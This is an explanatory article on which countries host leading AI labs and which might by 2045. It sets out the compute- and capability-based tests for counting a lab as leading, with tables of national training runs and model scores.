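# Which countries host leading AI labs, and which may by 2045

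## What a frontier AI lab is and where the 2045 question comes from

A frontier AI lab, or leading lab, is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. There are few such labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are American companies or belong to one, and most of the other serious contenders, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese. Since 2023 forecasters have been asking which other countries might have a leading lab by 2045. The answer depends on chips, electricity, researchers and money. It also depends heavily on how large or how good a model must be for its maker to count as leading.

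### How a lab turns data into a product

A lab makes models. A model is a neural network, which is a very large web of simple calculating units, together with the numbers that set the strength of each connection, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights automatically by running examples through the network and slightly adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong.

Pre-training is the first stage and uses the most computing power. The developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound; a language model mostly learns to predict the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but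 is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Further training, or post-training, makes the model useful. This stage needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. The lab may train the model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical product. It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, while in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since the start of 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from giving models more computing time when they answer, rather than from size alone.

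Then the lab has to serve its users. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. Every answer costs computation, and the newer "reasoning" systems, which write out long intermediate steps before they reply, cost more. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it divided its computing power about evenly between serving them and doing research and training, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and spending.)

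A lab can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it open-weight. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. On an index of cybersecurity skills in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Companies anywhere can build on an open-weight model. This doesn't make them leading labs, because someone else trained the model, but it affects how much a country needs a leading lab of its own.

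### Measuring a training run

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The largest run that Epoch AI has estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros, and produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Labs rarely publish these figures now, so larger runs may well exist.

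A number like that means little until one turns it into chips and dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula for the conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Nvidia's H100, the chip that drove the AI boom of 2023, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A utilisation of 35 per cent is at the optimistic end of what Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on a closely related chip. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 46,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand of them would need five and a half months and cost roughly $800 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost is probably higher.

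Because these quantities grow so fast, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training runs for the top language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or some 10,000-fold in all, which is four orders of magnitude. At fivefold a year, a lab that trained the largest model in the world and never trained a bigger one would be a factor of ten behind after about 17 months, and a factor of a hundred behind in a little under three years. Any country that wants to keep a leading lab therefore has to keep paying for larger runs.

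### Chips, electricity, researchers and money

Chips come in many makes and generations, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI uses a conversion that compares only the chips' top speed on 8-bit arithmetic and ignores other differences that matter in real work, so the totals are approximate. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach more than twice that by January 2028.

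Hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, own most of this equipment. The five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself.

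A lab does not have to own the chips it uses, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use from cloud companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates, was using about 600,000. OpenAI's share was roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply, and Epoch AI estimates that all five labs together probably used less than half. That leaves plenty of AI computing power that no leading lab uses, and a newcomer without chips could in principle rent some of it if the owners, and the governments that regulate them, agree.

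Electricity use has risen with the number of chips. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, a short time compared with the years left until 2045, but finding the power for it can be harder.

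Researchers cost less in total than chips. Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, according to late-2025 press reports collected by Epoch AI. Computing for research and training took $4.1 billion and serving users $2.7 billion, which leaves roughly $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. But how much a lab gets from its computing depends on its researchers' skill. Of the $5 billion or so that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese labs, where final runs took 23 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. These three companies therefore spent roughly four to ten times as much on research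 computing as on the final runs that produced their models. A latecomer may be able to skip some of the experiments by learning from those ahead, but three companies are too few to show how much this would save.

Frontier labs now spend more than ordinary research budgets can provide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Customers now pay for a large part of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, so even at that rate its revenue would not cover its computing bill, let alone its staff. A lab in a third country would need customers on the same scale, or investors or a government willing to provide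 the money instead.

### The 2023 question list

The question about 2045 comes from *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of several hundred questions about the future of AI that the forecaster Nuño Sempere posted on 6 December 2023. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, developed the list, and Sempere completed it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, commissioned and funded the work because it wanted better models of how AI would progress.

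The authors rated each question's importance from one to three stars. They labelled most of the three-star questions with the kind of work that might answer them, such as a forecasting tournament, a longer research project or a rough numerical estimate. They marked some as probably impossible to settle.

One part of the list concerns who will be at the forefront of AI research. Eight questions, worded identically apart from the country, cover whether Russia, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia, India or Canada will have a leading lab "during any year between now and 2045". The ninth question is which three European Union countries are most likely to have leading labs in that period, and the tenth is whether any other country outside the EU will have one by 2030, 2035 or 2045. Britain and the Gulf states have no question of their own and fall under the tenth. Read literally, the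 tenth also covers India, which is missing from its list of excluded countries, presumably by oversight.

The wording makes it easier to qualify. A lab that qualified in 2029 and had dropped out by 2031 would still count. A lab is considered leading if, in the last two years, it has made a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever. A separate three-star question is whether the largest training run in various years up to 2040 will take place in an American, Chinese or European lab, with no other options.

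The questions on Israel and India got three stars and were recommended for forecasting tournaments. Those on the other six countries, the EU and the rest of the world got two stars. The stated reason for Israel was that its government "seems competent in a way which other countries are not", with its successful effort to become a nuclear power as the example. The stated reasons for India were its huge size and the technical competence of Indians at home and abroad.

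These one-line notes argue that the question is important, not that the answer is likely to be yes, but they still show what seemed to matter in 2023. The case for Israel assumes that a capable state could create a lab, much as states once built bombs, and the case for India rests on people. Neither note mentions chips, electricity or private capital. The authors knew that chips mattered. Elsewhere on the list they ask about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and explain that almost all the chips for cutting-edge training runs come from there. But they were writing when OpenAI ran on about 0.2 gigawatts, and over the next two years its computing power grew roughly seventeenfold. A case for any of these countries now also has to account for that growth.

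The authors hoped that forecasters would take up the questions, and suggested Manifold, a prediction-market site, if there was room for only one platform. Metaculus, a rival site where members post probabilities and earn scores once the outcome is known, turned part of the list into a series instead. The series, *Future of AI*, opened on 31 January 2024 and runs to January 2048. Most of its 69 questions build on the list. Metaculus also carries a question on how many new labs will become leading ones within two years of their founding. It is nearly the same as one on the list, but its cut-off is 2030 instead of 2035.

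The people who ask care where the labs are because a government can most easily impose rules on companies in its own jurisdiction. So the list includes questions on whether the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others will make labs register large training runs in advance. A country with no leading lab can still regulate what is sold to its citizens, but it has much less say over what the labs build, how safely they build it and who gets to use it first.

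## Tests for calling a lab leading

The 2023 question list defined a leading lab by the size of its training runs, and most later definitions do the same. Size became the usual test because it has been a good guide to quality. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that spending on computing had reliably produced better models, and cites scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. Chips were also so scarce that companies with billions to spend could wait months or years for a large order. A lab that has completed a very large training run therefore has money, chips and engineers, and probably a good model.

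The list's hundredfold compute test is generous, though. Grok 4 is still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, and a hundredth of that is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same prices, a run of that size would cost about $8 million, plus staff and experiments, which a large university could afford.

The two-year window makes the test even easier to pass. A lab has to be within a factor of a hundred of the largest run when it trains its model, and it then keeps its status for two years. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, the largest run grows 25-fold in that time. A lab that barely qualified could then be 2,500 times behind and still count as leading. The tenfold compute test has the same window but a cut-off of one tenth, so a lab that barely qualified under it could be 250 times behind.

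### Working out the size of a run

For a language model, one can usually calculate the FLOP count from two numbers that the makers of open-weight models often publish:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. When the network predicts a token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or about four more per parameter.

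The Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It reported that the model had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The largest run at the time was GPT-4, which used between five and six times as much, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Falcon therefore passed both the tenfold and hundredfold tests. The GPT-4 figure is the less certain of the two, because OpenAI never published one and Epoch AI had to estimate it from the chips and the training time. But Falcon would fail the tenfold test only if GPT-4 used more than 1.8 times the estimated compute.

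By the 2023 list's own definition, the United Arab Emirates already had a leading lab three months before Sempere posted the list, yet its tenth question treats a leading lab in the rest of the world as a matter for 2030 or later. PeterWildeford's Metaculus question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (2023) resolved yes on 6 September 2023, the day Falcon 180B came out.

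Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 671 billion would give an answer eighteen times too high.

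When a developer publishes neither number and nobody knows what hardware it used, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It takes the median of these results. Its researchers tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

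Errors of that size rarely matter when the cut-off is a factor of a hundred, but they matter a lot near a stricter cut-off. The compute test is also somewhat circular if high scores are the evidence for a large training run, because it then partly measures capability.

### Turning compute gaps into years

A ratio of FLOP is hard to picture, so it helps to work out how long ago the leader was making runs of the same size:

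gap in years = log(size ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth of the largest run)

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold. Varying the rate within that range changes the result only a little, but a real slowdown would change it much more.

| Growth of the largest run per year | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 4× | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
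| 5× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The first row may matter most for 2045. Nineteen more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the largest run by about 19 trillion, so growth will almost certainly slow down well before then. If it slows to a doubling each year, labs whose runs are nearly seven years behind will pass the hundredfold test. The years in the table don't measure how long a lab would need to catch up, which depends on how fast it can increase the size of its own runs.

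### Narrower and fixed cut-offs

Several Metaculus questions from 2023 use a narrower category, the "Frontier AI lab". Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* copies the background text of one of them. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that qualified on 28 April 2023, and adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would qualify with about ten times more training compute. The cut-off evidently depended on compute, and a tenfold increase would have added a Russian company, Yandex, to a list of American-owned labs.

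Such a list also goes out of date quickly. In 2023 it included Microsoft but not Meta. Meta is now among the five American labs whose computing Epoch AI tracks, and Microsoft is not. Metaculus members expected about six labs to qualify at the end of 2025, in answer to the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023), from dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred.

Lawmakers have preferred fixed compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration said that May that it would scrap the rules. A developer can check whether it has crossed a fixed threshold without knowing anything about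 other labs' runs, but the threshold doesn't rise as training runs grow. On the same assumptions as for Grok 4, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs about $16 million.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The 33 included models from the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French company Mistral. The first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. From the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

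Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast and compared fixed thresholds with a relative one. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90 per cent intervals). In their forecast, the number of new models above each fixed threshold rises faster every year. With a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

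These are counts of models, and one lab can release several a year, so the number of labs is smaller. Still, the contrast shows why a fixed threshold is no use for a question about 2045. By then, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will be little evidence of whether a lab is near the frontier. The RAND Forecasting Initiative already has a question about runs of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

### Why compute tests are getting weaker

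A relative test only works if someone knows the size of the largest run. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. The sample is a selection and doesn't cover every system. Still, most of the best models are closed, so the missing figure tends to be the one that other labs must be measured against.

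Undisclosed training runs could make a large difference to the hundredfold test. Grok 4, which had the largest known run, came out in July 2025. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after that, it reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's. That would raise the test's cut-off from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab with a recent run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would wrongly pass on the public figures, and nobody outside the leading labs could tell.

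The formula above covers text that a model processes during pre-training. When the model is trained further with reinforcement learning, it also generates many attempts of its own, and nobody can count the FLOP unless the lab discloses how many. Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because these models use extra computation when they answer, so the usual relationship between scores and training compute may not hold.

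Compute tests also miss labs that build on someone else's open-weight model. Epoch AI doesn't count variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as separate large models, so a lab in Tokyo or Toronto could produce a strong model by training an existing one further and still fail every compute test.

DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less training compute than Falcon 180B had fifteen months earlier, but it was a far better model. Better data, better designs and training on the outputs of stronger models let a lab get more from each FLOP. Compute still matters because the leaders can use most of the same improvements on much larger runs. But a lab with a hundredth of the leaders' compute may be much less than 2.9 years behind in what its models can do.

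### Testing the models instead

Under the capability test, a lab is leading if its best model, however it was made, is no more than twelve months behind the best in the world on a broad index of benchmarks. The obvious index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark stops being useful once the top models get nearly everything right. The ECI avoids this problem by linking easier and harder benchmarks through models tested on both.

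The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation, in which e is the mathematical constant 2.718:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope is how sharply it separates models near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for instance, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but as a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

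Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a twelve-month lag is about 14 points. The choice of twelve months affects whether China passes. Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but by 14 months at the worst point, when China would have failed the test.

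Measuring the gap in months is complicated because new models arrive in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three methods: counting from the release of the frontier model that scores just above the trailing model, counting from the release of the one just below it, or comparing smooth trend lines, which scaling01 prefers. Suppose a lab released a model with an ECI of 140 on 1 November 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o1 scored 142.7 that December. The lab's model would fail the test if measured against o1-mini, which puts it nearly 14 months behind, but pass if measured against o1, which puts it ten and a half months behind.

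The scores are uncertain too. The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini is about five points wide, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the recent rate. A lab's position also depends on when models are released. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A lab near the limit can drop out because a competitor releases a model, then return a month later with one it was already training.

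A more serious problem is that developers can train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this may lead the index to overrate some models. Labs that are catching up have a good reason to do it, since a high score is an easy way to attract customers and government support. Labs can also use distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The resulting model can be good, but the lab might not have been able to build it without the stronger model to copy.

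In practice, the capability test can be harder to apply to smaller countries. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. A national model that few outsiders have tested may therefore have no ECI, and the test cannot be applied without one.

### Counting models and counting chips

Newspapers often compare countries by the number of "notable" models they produce. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe, as Scientific American reported. In Epoch AI's database, the usual source for such counts, a model is notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, received over 1,000 citations, was historically important or was heavily used.

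The number of notable models a country has is a reasonable measure of how active its researchers are, but a poor test for leading labs. A small, much-cited model counts as much as GPT-4, and a country could have several notable models with none near the frontier. The count also depends on which models the database's maintainers notice. Epoch AI warns that, for compute thresholds well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

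Computing capacity is a better guide to the future than past training runs, because a lab needs the chips before it can make the run. At the utilisation assumed for Grok 4, 100,000 H100s would take five and a half months to make a run of that size. In the same time, 10,000 could make a run a tenth as large, and 1,000 could make one a hundredth as large. If the true largest run is ten times the size of Grok 4's, matching it or reaching the same fractions of it would take ten times as many chips. Capacity is also harder to hide than a training run, because large data centres can be tracked through satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI does.

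But a country can have chips without having a lab, because their owner may rent them out or use them to serve customers instead of training models. Epoch AI keeps separate data on who owns AI chips and who uses them, but its estimates of use cover only the five American labs. For most other countries, one can find out roughly how many chips there are, but not how many a single developer could use in one training run.

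### Which country a lab belongs to

Every test gives a list of labs, but someone still has to assign each lab to a country. The 2023 list's definition of a leading lab has no rule for this. Most datasets use the organisation's home country, usually where it has its headquarters. The RAND question on 10²⁷ FLOP likewise distinguishes American from non-American "entities", so an American company's run in Norway would still count as American.

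A lab's headquarters and owner can be in different countries, as with Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company. Epoch AI describes every model at the frontier since 2023 as American. That is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American, because its Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in March 2025.

Another test is where the training chips are. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. This test would count those runs as Singaporean or Malaysian, although they are Chinese by headquarters and ownership. A country could then be credited with a leading lab just for hosting a foreign company's data centre, which is hardly what the question writers meant. Falcon 180B is a milder case. The institute that developed it and the institute's owner are in Abu Dhabi, but the training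 ran on Amazon's cloud.

The last possible rule is to assign a lab to the country its staff come from. The 2023 list comes close to this in its note on India, which includes Indians abroad. An Indian engineer at a lab in San Francisco adds to India's total under this rule and to America's under the other three. Large labs hire from so many countries that the rule would seldom give one clear answer, but unlike the others, it shows where the people who might start a new lab come from.

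The best rule depends on the reason for asking. Headquarters are a fair guide for a government that wants to regulate a lab. A government that wants assured access to the best models in a crisis also has to consider who owns the lab, since a foreign parent company or that company's government could cut off access.

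## Which countries pass each test today

In early December 2026, the United States and China pass the capability test. Only the United States passes the tenfold compute test, according to public estimates. The United States, China, France and Switzerland pass the hundredfold test, which the 2023 question list used. South Korea and Japan also pass it until later in December.

### The labs at the front

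Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table lists each lab's best model in Epoch AI's 1 September data, which cover more labs. Most of the newer names come from the leaderboard for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work.

| Lab | Country | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
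| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | – |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | Gemini 4 series |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | – |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
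| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | Muse Wonder 1.0 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | GLM-5.3 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | – |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | – |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | Mistral Large 4 |

All the American and Chinese labs here were within twelve months of the front when they released the model shown. MiniMax came closest to missing that limit, at ten to twelve months behind, depending on the counting method. ByteDance and Tencent also train large models, but neither has a score in these data.

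On 1 September, Moonshot's best model was slightly ahead of Google's and further ahead of SpaceXAI's and Meta's. The American lead then came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since released a new generation of models.

Google DeepMind counts as American here. An Epoch AI dataset from around the start of 2026 lists the Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but a mid-2026 version lists only the United States. If Britain got credit for Google DeepMind, it would pass the capability test and very probably both compute tests.

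### How far China is behind

The gap between the best American and Chinese models averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and never fell below four months. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

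scaling01 thought these results said little about general ability. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts, and there was no serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

The size of the gap also depends on the index. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On the ECI, K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out. scaling01 attributes the difference to how the indexes are built. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and labs can train for those skills quite easily with reinforcement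 learning. Unlike the ECI, the index also does not factor in how hard each benchmark is.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the gap as a percentage, with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Months are a better unit for this question, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. For most of that March, the best American model on the ECI was about ten points ahead of the best Chinese one, which is nearly nine months of progress at the recent rate. Those ten points were 6.5 per cent of the American score, but they would have been 4 per cent if Epoch AI had added 100 to every score when it set up the scale.

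Even the ECI may overstate China's position. Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models train harder for benchmarks than others do, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. scaling01 adds that American labs spend longer on safety testing before release, perhaps by a month, and were holding back stronger models in July. For example, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, and its estimated score of 161 was well above K3's. From the trends at Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 expected a Chinese lab to match that score eight or nine months after Mythos Preview's April release. This gap is a forecast of how long catching up will take, so it is longer than the gap found by looking back to when the leader had K3's score.

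The gap is wider on harder work. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, a model passes only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 10.8 per cent of attempts, the best Chinese model in 1.6 per cent and Kimi K3 in none. Such a strict pass mark exaggerates differences in reliability, and one vendor's test of one profession isn't conclusive, but the result fits the view that Chinese models do best on familiar benchmarks.

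A lab's lag also grows between its releases. American models passed K3's score in February or March 2026, so by early December K3 was nine to ten months behind the frontier. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 may have narrowed the gap, judging by its cybersecurity scores. Either way, China passes the capability test with a few months to spare.

### Notable models in 2025

For 2025, the AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so it may count a few twice.

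South Korea ranks third mostly because of LG AI Research, which made four of the notable models that year. Epoch AI's ECI data of September 2026 include no Korean developers, so they can't be used to tell whether the country is within a year of the front. Apart from American and Chinese labs, the data cover only Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Britain's Stability AI.

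### The compute cut-offs in December 2026

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still sets the public cut-offs at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the tenfold test and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the hundredfold test. The true cut-offs are probably higher. A LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, uses a figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training the newest models.

Several American labs pass the tenfold test on public estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13 per cent of its figure for Grok 4, though it calls both figures speculative. It put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the largest training run at the time. Google has not published enough for a good estimate of its recent models, but few people doubt that it passes.

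No recent Chinese training run with a public estimate used close to a tenth of Grok 4's compute. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025, used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 per cent of Grok 4's total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10²⁴ and Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴, so both also pass the hundredfold test. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, at 4.4 × 10²⁴, just misses it. Kimi K3 could change the result because it is much larger than Moonshot's earlier models, but these data include no estimate for it.

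China therefore has models within a year of the frontier that were trained with a few per cent of the compute used in the largest run. This is partly because the largest run, Grok 4, produced a weak model for its size. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower on the ECI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that it lacked improvements in training methods that other labs had made. A test with a cut-off based on one unusually large run will fail some labs that have very good models.

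In August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. This calculation leaves out every model without a compute estimate. A third country can still pass the hundredfold test with a small share of the total, because it needs only one qualifying training run.

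### The largest runs elsewhere

The table lists large training runs from other countries by date. Where the developer published parameters and tokens, the FLOP figure comes from the usual formula. For mixtures of experts, the table gives only the parameters each token uses. The last column gives each run's compute as a percentage of the largest known run's at the time: GPT-3 in 2021, Google's PaLM in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2024 and Grok 4 since July 2025. A run passes the hundredfold test at 1 per cent or more and the tenfold test at 10 per cent or more.

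| Country | Model and developer | Date | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | Share of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178 | 0.3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | about 100% |
| South Korea | HyperCLOVA, Naver | Sept 2021 | 82 | 0.3 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 47% |
| Russia | YaLM 100B, Yandex | June 2022 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Germany | Luminous Supreme, Aleph Alpha | 2022 | 70 | 0.56 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9% |
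| UAE | Falcon 180B, Technology Innovation Institute | Sept 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain, Aramco | Mar 2024 | 250 | 7 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22% |
| Canada | Command R+, Cohere | Apr 2024 | 104 | unpublished | unknown | probably over 1% |
| France | Mistral Large 2, Mistral | July 2024 | 123 | unpublished | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 42% |
| Israel | Jamba 1.5 Large, AI21 Labs | Aug 2024 | 94 | unpublished | unknown | probably over 1% |
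| South Korea | EXAONE 3.5, LG | Dec 2024 | 32 | 6.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B, National Institute of Informatics | Dec 2024 | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| South Korea | EXAONE 4.0, LG | July 2025 | 32 | 14 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| Switzerland | Apertus, ETH Zurich and EPFL | Sept 2025 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |
| India | Sarvam-105B, Sarvam AI | early 2026 | 10 | 12 | 7 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
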